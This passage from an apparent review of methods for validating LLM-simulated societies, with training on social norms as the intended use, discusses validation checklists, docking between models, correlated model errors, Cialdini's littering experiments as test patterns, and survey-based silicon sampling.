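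One person coded all 35 papers. Larooij and Törnberg think this matters less than usual because the task was to classify methods. But deciding whether a comparison with a "well-known pattern" is objective takes some judgement, so the exact counts may be off by a few. Later reviews by other teams, with different samples, also found that many simulations lack a human comparison.

### The yardstick applied to norms

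Larooij and Törnberg propose a minimum standard for validation. Validation should address the mechanism or outcome the model is meant to inform, and use data from people or from preregistered experiments, whose plans the researchers published in advance. The results should also hold across repeated runs and, where feasible, changes to important settings.

If the purpose is to train a model on norms, the agents' ratings are the outcome that matters, so a validation study should test whether the agents prefer the answers people prefer, and by about as much, in the kinds of situation where the trained model will be used. Researchers would need people to rate the same answers, and would then collect the agents' ratings again with new random seeds, differently formatted personas and another underlying model.

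Realistic dialogue is the wrong target for this purpose. Agents could supply a good training signal even if they talked in stilted paragraphs, as long as their ratings agreed with people's. A transcript of the bus stop could fool every reader and still come with ratings that penalise the woman who told the intruder off. Fluent dialogue can also hide a lack of conflict, which matters because enforcing a norm takes some unpleasantness. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, warn that safety training can stop agents from showing conflict and aggression that are part of real social life. A developer who trains on the transcripts themselves needs the agents to act as people act, which realistic dialogue doesn't guarantee.

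Larooij and Törnberg give human judgement too little weight here. They discount untrained raters because such raters are bad at spotting machine-written text. But a norm simulation has to match ordinary people's views of what is appropriate, so they are the right people to ask whether someone in a transcript was rude, even if they can't tell whether a model wrote it.

Of the training studies, SOTOPIA-π comes closest to this standard, because its human scores showed that GPT-4 was lenient about social rules, which no test of believable dialogue would have revealed.

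### Six principles for a simulated society

*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist named after the initials of its six principles. A September 2026 version applies the checklist to 576 studies from 350 papers. The percentages below exclude studies that didn't report enough to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that meet it | What it would catch at the bus stop |
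|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | 85% | Ten copies of one polite commuter |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what others do | 93% | A prompt reporting nine objections that no agent made |
| Memory | Agents carry experience forward | 84% | An intruder with no record of yesterday's telling-off |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't dictate the result | 47% | An instruction to object to queue-jumpers |
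| Unawareness | Agents can't infer what the study tests | 38% | Agents that play along with an obvious study of norms |
| Realism | Researchers compare the result with human data | 36% | A queue that matches only a theory of queues |

Only 14 studies met all six. Work on norms did badly on realism. Only 24 per cent of studies of how norms and institutions emerge met that requirement, and 8 per cent of the 13 studies of norms, compliance and sanctioning did. The figure for minimal control is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues used six language models to judge the prompts. One model passed 28 per cent of the studies and another 73 per cent, and on a small sample the models agreed only moderately with human coders.

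Zhou and colleagues also reran five published simulations. In one, 56 per cent of agents came to believe a piece of fake news when given the original prompt, which told them to show confirmation bias (the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views), compared with 33 per cent without that instruction. In another, the agents' friendships tended towards patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", as a well-known theory predicts. The share of groups that fitted the theory fell from 61 to 34 per cent in a redesigned version that no longer revealed the theory to the agents. In a third, the rerun reproduced the original result, a network in which a few agents had very many friends.

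These reruns show that the researchers' wording produced much of what they reported, but not that the societies are more human without it. People have confirmation bias, whereas the agents without the instruction were very hard to fool. They rejected a story about hurricanes at the equator by recalling elementary geography, and nearly all runs with scientific falsehoods ended within five rounds with every agent disbelieving them. Removing the researchers' influence leaves the language model's own tendencies, which may be less like people's than the scripted behaviour was.

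Realism is therefore the one principle that a training signal must satisfy. The others help explain a mismatch once someone has found one. For example, telling agents to object to queue-jumpers might do no harm if their ratings then matched people's in situations that nobody had used to write the instruction.

### Documentation, diversity and the world around the agents

Other proposals address faults that the checklist could miss. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) extends ODD, the standard template for describing agent-based models, to cover the agents' architecture and identities, the model's settings, how the code builds each prompt and interprets each reply, and validation.

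Downes and colleagues show why this matters by rebuilding a published game in which 24 agents play in pairs and score points for choosing the same letter. The original prompt asked the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. When Downes and colleagues addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on the letter M, compared with 7 of 20 under the original prompt, and the runs settled three times as fast. They used a different model from the original study, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The distinction is relevant to norms because an agent can rate a scene as an observer or stand in the queue as a player.

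Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 simulations and found that none fully specified its main call to the model, though here too a single person did the coding. Better documentation would reveal when nobody else can rebuild a simulated society, or when a rating prompt lists the approved values in advance, but it wouldn't correct the norms of a fully documented society that gets them wrong.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, are concerned with agents that all behave like an "average persona". In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people but chose the numbers in between much less often. Simulated agents may match the human average but vary far too little, and that variation can determine whether anyone enforces a norm. Suppose bystanders confront someone who breaks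 a norm when their annoyance reaches 8 out of 10. If ten people average 5, two of them might be at 9 and speak up, but nobody would speak up in a group of ten agents who are all at 5.

Of 21 influential studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 14 compared their results with some human baseline. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those nine found that the agents varied less than people do. Where variation is too low, Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers claim only broad qualitative patterns and treat exact proportions and the paths of individual agents with suspicion. This limit rules out most uses of a simulated society to train models, since ratings are quantities and transcripts record individual paths. A developer could justify such uses only by showing that the agents' ratings vary about as much as people's do.

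Li and Tao argued in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (March 2026) that a network of agents exchanging messages is not yet a society, because people's behaviour also depends on what they can see, what they can do, and what they stand to lose. They therefore want the simulator to specify, at every step, what each agent observes, which agents may act, and how their actions change the world. At the bus stop, a passenger at the back may not notice the intruder, and the bus may leave before anyone can object. If the simulator shows every agent everything and lets them speak in turn, it may produce far more criticism than a real stop would, and an observer would mistake the effect of turn-taking for a strict norm. Sandbox simulated almost none of these conditions, because its agents could only answer and comment.

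Li and Tao don't test their argument with an experiment, but Ye and colleagues provide some evidence for it. In their simulation of 100 agents posting about AI regulation, doubling the number of posts in each agent's feed from five to ten raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 54 to 57 per cent. Starting from a network with somewhat more like-minded neighbours raised that share from 46 to 54 per cent. Both effects are modest, and far smaller than the effect of Ye and colleagues' bullet points in the other experiment.

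### The case for optimism

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. Their position paper calls these simulations a promising research method. Wu and colleagues summarise the paper as saying that simulations could overcome the practical barriers to collecting data from people, provided researchers deal with problems such as bias and lack of diversity. Li and Tao also attribute to Anthis, Liu and colleagues the view that the individual agent is the main bottleneck, so sufficiently human agents would produce realistic group behaviour.

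There are good arguments for this. Schelling's model shows that some group patterns appear even when the agents are very simple, and language-model agents can produce the reasons, complaints and apologies that people use to negotiate norms. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that every empirical method is sensitive to something. Other fields responded to this problem by making checks routine. Even Larooij and Törnberg think these simulations can be useful in the early stages of developing a theory.

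Better models may not solve everything, because they may also be better at guessing what a study is testing. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, recent models correctly inferred a study's purpose 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for older models in the pilot. The two sets of studies differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The hopeful position is most convincing when the simulation has a narrow purpose and is inexpensive to check. A developer who wants a simulated town to rate a chatbot's replies has to show that its ratings agree with people's on replies not used to set it up, a test the developer can afford. The developer doesn't have to show that the town would gossip, trade or vote like a real one.

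## Docking and pattern-oriented modelling: comparing a society with other models and with several patterns at once

A simulated town whose ratings match people's on a few hundred test replies may still disagree with them on the next thousand. Whether it does depends largely on why the first ratings matched. In the bus-stop example, three different mechanisms produced the same 2 per cent of queue-jumpers. Docking and pattern-oriented modelling can help distinguish such mechanisms.

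### Fitting one model inside another

In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tried to reproduce the results of one artificial society inside another. They called this docking, after the docking of two dissimilar spacecraft. They started with Axelrod's model of how culture spreads and tried to get the same results in Sugarscape, a much larger model by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which agents search for sugar, trade, fight and have children.

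Axelrod's agents are villages on a square grid. Each has five cultural attributes, such as dress or religious practice, and each attribute has one of fifteen values. At every step the program picks a village, one of its neighbours and one attribute. If the two villages match on that attribute, the first copies the neighbour on another attribute where they differ. Similar neighbours therefore grow more similar, while neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. The run ends when all neighbours are either identical or completely different. Axelrod found, to his surprise, that the number of separate cultural regions left at the end rises and then falls as the grid gets bigger.

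To dock the models, the team stopped Sugarscape's agents from moving, put one on every cell, limited their sight to their four neighbours and gave them Axelrod's rule for cultural change. They then compared the two models in twelve conditions. In eleven, the results did not differ significantly. In the twelfth, a 20-by-20 grid, Axelrod's model left 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape left 9.23.

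The cause was the order in which agents acted. Sugarscape worked through a shuffled list, so every agent acted once before any acted twice. Axelrod's program drew an agent at random each time, so some acted twice while others waited. The team had noticed this difference beforehand but thought it too small to bother with. When they changed Sugarscape to draw agents at random, its average rose to 14.8 and the tests no longer found a difference between the models. Two months later, Axtell found another discrepancy. In Axelrod's model the active village copied its neighbour, but in Sugarscape the neighbour copied the active agent. This gave villages at the edge of the grid a different chance of changing in each model.

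The harness of a language-model society also has to call its agents in some order. If three bystanders always get a turn before the queue-jumper can answer, he may be criticised three times, whereas if turns come in random order, he may apologise after the first criticism. A developer would therefore teach a model different amounts of criticism depending on which set of transcripts they used, even though the agents were the same.

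Axtell and colleagues distinguish three grades of agreement between models:

- Numerical identity means that both models give exactly the same numbers, which nobody expects when chance plays a part.
- Distributional equivalence means that, over many runs, statistical tests cannot tell the two sets of results apart.
- Relational equivalence means that the results of both models are related in the same way, for example by rising and then falling as the grid grows.

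The mismatch on the largest grid ruled out distributional equivalence, but relational equivalence still held because both models ended up with fewer regions on that grid than on the 10-by-10 one.

The usual statistical test is badly suited to showing that two models are equivalent. It assumes the models are the same unless there is enough evidence against it, so researchers who run fewer simulations are more likely to "find" equivalence. Axtell and colleagues would rather have researchers show that any difference is smaller than some agreed amount. This matters for language-model societies because most of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed ran their simulation only once, and with one run each, almost any two societies would pass the usual test.

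Docking also made new experiments possible. With fixed agents, Sugarscape's version of the 10-by-10 grid left 21.3 cultural regions on average. When the same number of agents roamed in search of sugar and met new neighbours, an average of 1.1 cultures remained. When the program paired agents at random, only one culture remained in each of the ten runs. So whether local customs survive in a simulated society may depend mostly on who meets whom, and a town where everyone reads everyone's posts could settle on one norm regardless of which language model plays the inhabitants. The whole docking exercise took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours.

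### The same society on different language models

The easiest way to dock a language-model society is to run it again on another base model, with the same personas, harness and questions. Disagreements are useful because they reveal errors. If bystanders object to queue-jumping in one run and ignore it in the other, at least one of the two societies is wrong about any given group of people. Such differences can be large. In Ye and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the same formatting change greatly changed cooperation on GPT-5.2 but had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2.

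Agreement is much less informative to a developer. Different companies train their models on overlapping text and use similar methods to make them helpful and polite, so two models can make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that pairs of models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Picking the best model from each company is therefore a poor way to get independent answers.

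Nor does it help much to add more models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84 per cent of the answers right, while the best single model got 91 per cent. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) refers, gives the number of independent estimators that a correlated group is worth:

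n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent models, and adding more models at that correlation could not raise the figure above 2. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about pictures were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters.

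Those questions have correct answers, and norms might be different. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of behaviour and place, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average human rating than the own ratings of any of the 555 participants. Three other models beat between 96 and 99 per cent of the participants. So if two societies running on these models agreed about a norm, they would usually be right.

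But the models' errors were correlated too. On a scale of appropriateness from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 predicted that people would give reading in church 2.7, but they gave it 6.4. If a second model makes the same mistake, docking will not reveal it, and a model trained on either society will learn to judge reading in church more harshly than people do.

Models agree with one another more than people do, especially about why an action is wrong. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models 500 short moral cases. Three leading models of the time agreed with one another on 91 per cent of the verdicts, compared with 88 per cent among people. When raters judged an action wrong in an everyday case, they also picked the principles that made it wrong, such as harm or broken promises. The overlap in these choices, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.69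 between two leading models, 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. So if ten agents running on three different base models all criticise a queue-jumper for the same reason, that is little evidence that people would give that reason.

Most of what happens in a simulated society is open-ended talk, where the evidence needs more careful interpretation. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar they were in meaning. Answers from different models averaged 71 to 82 per cent similarity, while randomly paired answers scored between 10 and 20 per cent.

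That comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because any two answers to the same request have something in common, and Jiang and colleagues note that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline of pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 80 per cent. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river.

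Neither team measured how alike people's answers would be. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) did so on creative tasks and found much less variety among models than among people. Models may also be growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When they asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

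A developer should therefore treat a second base model as an easy way to find faults. If people have already rated some of the scenes, the developer can also count how often the two models make the same mistake on those scenes, which gives an idea of how far to trust their agreement on unrated ones.

### The same norm in explicit rules

Comparing a language-model society with a rule-based model avoids shared errors from training text, because the rule-based model has none. Suppose a modeller simulates a bus stop in twenty lines of code, where each passenger objects to a queue-jumper once their annoyance passes a personal threshold, which drops whenever somebody else objects. The modeller then makes the same changes to the rule-based model and the language-model society, such as adding passengers or having one person object first.

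In the rule-based stop, one objection may set off several more. If the language-model passengers still say nothing after the first objection, they may not be responding to one another's sanctions, and the modeller can check the transcripts for this. Relational equivalence is the sensible standard here, because the modeller invented the thresholds and there is no reason to expect the exact numbers to agree. If the two societies respond alike, the twenty-line model explains the pattern more clearly than the language model does, though it can't produce the conversations that a developer wants to train on.

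Successful docking would not show that either society resembles a real bus stop. Axtell and colleagues say that docking does not replace comparison with the outside world. The rule-based model is also independent only if no language model helped write it.

Tang and Törnberg (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, had a language model propose explicit rules for a simulation instead of playing the agents. This is a convenient way to get a model whose every step a researcher can inspect. For Schelling's model of segregation, it produced a rule much like his, but with the number of nearby vacant sites as an added factor. The households also moved to a random empty site, whereas Schelling's moved to the nearest satisfactory one. The simulation still produced segregated clusters, so it agreed with Schelling's relationally. But Tang and Törnberg warn that the language model may have recognised Schelling's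 model from its training text and repeated it. The agreement would then be uninteresting, because both models would derive from the same article.

### Several weak patterns instead of one strong one

Ecologists faced a similar problem with simulated forests and animal populations, where many rules could produce the same map. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presented a general strategy for finding out how such systems work. A modeller collects several patterns from the real system, preferably at different levels, and keeps only the mechanisms that reproduce all of them. Each pattern can be weak, meaning that many wrong mechanisms would also produce it.

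Several weak patterns together can rule out more wrong mechanisms than one strong pattern. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 wrong mechanisms. A strong pattern that only a tenth of them can produce leaves ten. Four weak patterns that half of them can each produce leave about six (100 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½), provided that passing one test doesn't make a mechanism more likely to pass the next. Patterns from different levels are more likely to meet that condition. A society tuned to match how often one person litters will probably also match how often two people do, but it won't necessarily match how quickly a clean street fills with litter.

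### Littering in a parking garage

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) provides a good set of patterns because its experiments were designed to separate what people do from what they approve of. In the first experiment, 139 visitors to a hospital returned to their cars and found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper. The garage had no bin, and the researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it in litter. On the way to the car, each visitor passed a college-age stranger working for the researchers, who dropped a handbill on the floor in half the cases.

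Visitors littered more when the floor was already dirty. Seeing the stranger drop a handbill made them litter more in the dirty garage and less in the clean one. Cialdini and colleagues think the falling handbill drew attention to the floor, and so to what most people did there.

The researchers got the idea for another experiment on a windy day, when litter blew against a wall and looked as if someone had swept it into a line. Almost nobody littered that day after seeing the stranger do so. The researchers later swept the litter into piles on purpose. The garage still had just as much litter, but the piles suggested that somebody disapproved of it. In a library car park, they varied the message on the handbill, from a request not to litter to an invitation to visit an art museum.

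Now take three simulated societies, each of which a modeller could tune to match the average human rate of littering:

- In the reciting society, agents know the rule against littering and follow it more strictly when something reminds them of it. What other people do makes no difference.
- In the copying society, agents do what most people seem to have done in that place, especially when something draws their attention to the floor. Approval makes no difference.
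- In the third society, agents have both kinds of expectation, about what others do and about what others approve of, and act on whichever the scene brings to mind.

| Human pattern | Share of people who littered | Reciting | Copying | Both expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People litter more where there is already litter | 41% on a dirty floor, 11% on a clean one | Eliminated | Survives | Survives |
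| Seeing someone litter has opposite effects on dirty and clean floors | Dirty: from 32% to 54%. Clean: from 14% to 6% | Eliminated | Survives | Survives |
| After seeing someone litter, people litter less if the existing litter is in piles | 18% with piles, 45% with scattered litter | Survives | Eliminated | Survives |
| People litter less after a reminder of the rule | 10% with the reminder, 25% with the museum message | Survives | Eliminated | Survives |

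The reciting agents fail the first two tests because they don't treat a dirty floor as a reason to litter, and because seeing the handbill fall reminds them of the rule in both garages. The copying agents fail the last two because neither a broom nor a printed request changes how many people have littered. No single row eliminates every society but the third. The second row adds to the first because it also eliminates a cruder copying society, whose agents imitate the last person they saw. They would litter more after watching the stranger litter, whether the floor was clean or dirty.

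How closely a society should match these figures depends on how reliable they are. In the first experiment, neither the rise from 32 to 54 per cent nor the fall from 14 to 6 was statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects was. It would therefore be a mistake to reject a society because 45 per cent of its agents littered instead of 54, but reasonable to reject one in which the two effects went in the same direction. The relational grade of agreement suits these experiments better than the distributional one.

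If there were more candidates, the third society might not be the only one to pass. Agents that cared only about avoiding a fine would pass the third test, because piles of litter could mean that a caretaker is nearby. They would have more trouble with the details of the fourth. Littering fell steadily as the message came closer to the subject of littering, from 25 per cent for the museum to 22 for voting, 18 for switching off lights, 15 for recycling and 10 for not littering, but a request to recycle doesn't make a fine for littering more likely. The overall trend was significant, though the only two messages that differed significantly from each other were the museum invitation and the request not to litter. A follow-up, *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, found that drawing people's attention to what others approve of reduced littering in both clean and littered places. Agents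 that merely copy others would fail this further test.

Researchers can also ask the surviving agents about their expectations. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model three questions about the same case: whether an act is morally right, whether people do it, and whether the model would do it. For the garage, researchers should replace the first question with whether other visitors would disapprove, to match Bicchieri's definition.

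### Patterns that the model has not read about

The littering experiments are famous and probably appear many times in a language model's training data. An agent that recognises the garage could give the expected answer to every row of the table without having any expectations about other visitors. Tang and Törnberg tried to get around the same problem by adding a second case, the "spiral of silence", in which people keep quiet because they think they are in the minority, but that theory has also been in textbooks for decades.

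One of the 1990 results could help to detect recitation. In a women's dormitory, 10.7 per cent of residents littered when the floor in front of their mailboxes was clean, but only 3.6 per cent did when a single piece of watermelon rind lay on it. Cialdini and colleagues explained that one conspicuous piece of litter draws attention to how clean the rest of the floor is. However, FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which dirty surroundings again mattered but a single piece of litter could lead people to litter more. The table omits this pattern because of that conflict. If a simulated society neatly reproduces the watermelon effect, its language models may have learned it from the 1990 article, so researchers should check whether the effect persists when they replace the rind and the mailboxes with something unfamiliar.

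At least one pattern should therefore be new. Cialdini and colleagues recorded what people did with their own handbills, but a developer who trains on ratings needs to know how harshly people judge somebody else for dropping one. Researchers could describe a man dropping a handbill in a clean garage, a littered one and one with litter swept into piles, and ask people to rate how appropriate his action was in each. At the 34 cents a judgement that Huffman and colleagues paid, ratings of all three scenes from 200 people would cost about $200. The simulated society should rate the same scenes before anyone publishes the human results.

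The table also lacks a group-level pattern. Cialdini and colleagues used how long people in an amusement park held on to their handbills to predict that a clean path would stay clean for a long time and then collect litter faster and faster. They never observed this, because an assistant picked up each newly dropped handbill. A researcher could film a clean path, record when the second, fifth and twentieth pieces of litter appear, and compare those times with the ones in the simulation. Later models may learn the published results in training, so tests of the next generation of simulated societies will need to measure something else.

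## Survey comparisons: the silicon-sampling debate

Surveys are the largest store of human answers that researchers can compare with a simulation. A national survey records thousands of people's answers to the same questions, along with details about each person. An experimenter can describe one respondent to a language model, ask it the same questions and compare its answers with that person's. This tests whether single agents answer as people do, but not how the agents would treat one another.

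### Voters made from backstories

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) coined the term "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and the records of participants in the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. A program turned each record into a short first-person backstory with details such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and churchgoing. The text ended with an unfinished sentence about how the person had voted, and the researchers recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name.

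GPT-3 learned from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. Argyle and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the problem in two:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B

Here P(V) is the share of people who vote a certain way, P(B) is how common a backstory is, and P(V | B) is how likely someone with that backstory is to vote that way. The survey supplies P(B), so the model only has to get P(V | B) right. Argyle and colleagues call a model's ability to do this for many kinds of people algorithmic fidelity, and they ask for repeated evidence of four things:

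- readers can't tell the model's answers from human ones;
- readers can infer the backstory from the answers;
- the answers follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content;
- ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

GPT-3 did well on all four. In one study it listed four words to describe Republicans or Democrats, and 2,873 people rated its lists alongside human ones. They judged 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's lists and 61.7 per cent of the human lists to be written by humans. In the voting study, simulated and real votes agreed in 85 to 89 per cent of cases, and the correlation between them was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended, so that text can't have included the result.

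The backstories made votes easier to predict by including the voter's party. Simulated and real votes agreed for 97 per cent of strong partisans, but in 2020 for only 53 per cent of pure independents, with a correlation of 0.02. Argyle and colleagues reply that independents are hard for anyone to predict. That is fair, but predicting most everyday norms is more like predicting the votes of independents than those of partisans. Nothing in a typical persona predicts how harshly a 50-year-old pharmacist will judge a queue-jumper as reliably as party membership predicts a vote.

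### Agents built from interviews

Argyle and colleagues did not expect a silicon respondent to match the particular person behind its backstory. Some of Smallville's creators later attempted this. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated all three two weeks later. The researchers prompted the model to imitate each person, giving it that person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, but leaving out the answers they were testing. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

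| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

When people answered the same questions again within two weeks, they repeated only 79.5 per cent of their earlier answers, so that is a fairer target for the agents than 100 per cent. The best-informed agents reached 92 per cent of that target. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85 per cent figure for which an earlier version of the study became known was also a ratio of this kind, not the share of answers the agents got right.

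The table also shows that ordinary silicon sampling, which relies on demographic details, was only about one percentage point better than giving everybody the most common answer. Most simulated societies have only these details.

Interviews didn't help the agents predict people's choices in economic games. The agents' average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for people repeating their own choices, and the agents favoured whatever earned the most money too strongly. These errors matter for norms because such games test whether people will give up money to do what others think is right. Interviews are also expensive. A developer who can get two hours from each of a thousand people could ask them to rate scenes instead, so interviewing them makes sense only if the agents will judge far more scenes than the people could.

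### The first objections

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) also used the American election surveys, but looked beyond averages. Synthetic respondents with the same demographic profile disagreed with one another much less than real people do. Social scientists also use surveys to estimate relationships, such as how opinion changes with age when other characteristics stay the same, and the synthetic data often gave wrong estimates of such relationships. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, report that 48 per cent of Bisbee and colleagues' synthetic estimates differed significantly from the human ones, and that 32 per cent of those, or about 15 per cent of all the estimates, had the opposite sign.

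Bisbee and colleagues also found that the answers changed with small differences in wording and between model updates. A developer who collected ratings from the same simulated society in spring and again in summer might therefore train two models that behave differently, without changing anything.

Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared language models' answers with people's on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Models trained on human feedback came closest to the opinions of liberal, well-off, well-educated and non-religious Americans. An agent can therefore stand in for anyone else only if its persona shifts the model away from these default opinions.

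Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argued that personas represent identity groups badly in two ways. They flatten a group by reducing its diversity to a single representative position, and they misportray it by giving answers that its real members don't. For example, a simulated congregation would be flattened if everyone in it held the same moderate view of divorce. It would be both flattened and misportrayed if they all held a view that only outsiders attribute to them.

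It isn't clear that demographic personas usually help. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 70,000 answers by Americans with those of two small open models, each prompted with and without a persona of up to eight attributes. The personas did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse, especially on a few questions and for under-represented groups. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared many ways of setting up a silicon sample. The set-ups that most often beat a benchmark made from half of the human data tended to use little or no demographic information, which undermines the idea behind backstories.

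### Right totals, wrong people

A simulation can reproduce the overall answers to every survey question even if no simulated respondent gives a plausible combination of answers. Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether they disapprove of queue-jumping and whether they would tell a queue-jumper off, then ask 100 simulated respondents the same questions. The numbers below are invented.

| | Real people | Simulated respondents |
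|---|---|---|
| Disapprove and would object | 38 | 20 |
| Disapprove but would stay quiet | 12 | 30 |
| Don't disapprove but would object | 2 | 20 |
| Don't disapprove and would stay quiet | 48 | 30 |
| **Total who disapprove** | 50 | 50 |
| **Total who would object** | 40 | 40 |

Both totals match exactly, but half of the simulated objections come from respondents who see nothing wrong with queue-jumping, compared with one in twenty of the real ones. In the simulated group, objecting is almost unrelated to disapproval, so it can't usefully be called a sanction. Researchers can easily cause this problem by accident, because most ask a model each question in a separate call. Among respondents with the same persona, the answers to different questions are then paired at random.

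Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure that detects this. They treat each respondent as a list of 100 answers. For every real person, they find the simulated respondent with the most similar list and record how different the two lists are. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how badly the simulation serves the people it represents worst. Then they divide it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours:

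coverage gap = (95th-percentile distance from people to the nearest simulated respondent) / (95th-percentile distance from people to the nearest other person)

A gap of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would. Kumagae and Kaneko got 1.00 when they replaced the simulated people with real ones. They then tested six language models on two American surveys, giving each model up to three of a respondent's earlier answers. The gap was 1.20 to 1.28 on the World Values Survey and 1.28 to 1.37 on the election survey.

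A crude program that draws each answer separately from the human totals, as in the right-hand column of the table, scored 1.16 and 1.25, better than all six language models. A standard statistical model that also reproduces how strongly each pair of answers is associated scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both programs used the human data, so the comparison isn't fair to the language models, but it gives an idea of how much they miss.

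The models did poorly partly because their totals were wrong. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the totals, all six did better than the crude program, so the models do capture some of the links between answers. They still did worse than the statistical model. Using larger models such as GPT-5.4, or giving a model all of a respondent's earlier answers, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Generating more respondents helped little. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, compared with 1.00 for the crude program.

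### When the persona decides too much

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, looked for the reason. They took 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and created a persona for each respondent. Each persona listed 31 attributes, including the person's ratings of 21 values such as following rules or helping others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered as each persona 15 questions that the real person had also answered, about topics such as trust, immigration and religion.

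Suchecki and Florès measured how much the answers varied and how much of that variation they could predict from the persona. The table gives both as a share of the variation among people.

| Variation in answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the persona | 19.2% | 61.7% | 46.8% |
| Not predictable from the persona | 80.8% | 25.5% | 14.7% |
| Total | 100% | 87.2% | 61.5% |

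People with similar recorded characteristics give different answers for reasons that no questionnaire recorded. The models' answers lack most of this individual variation, but they also exaggerate the differences between personas, which partly makes up for the missing spread. A researcher who checked only the overall spread, as Wu and colleagues recommend, would find Gemini close to the human figure and might well judge it acceptable.

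Gemini's simulated answers correlated 0.59 with the typical answer for someone with the same profile, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers, but only 0.28 with the answers of the actual person being simulated. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly did not reproduce individual differences either, since the variation between runs was only 12 per cent of the individual variation in people. The study may have made the answers more uniform by running Gemini at a setting where it nearly always gives its most likely answer, and by putting the values last in each persona, just before the question.

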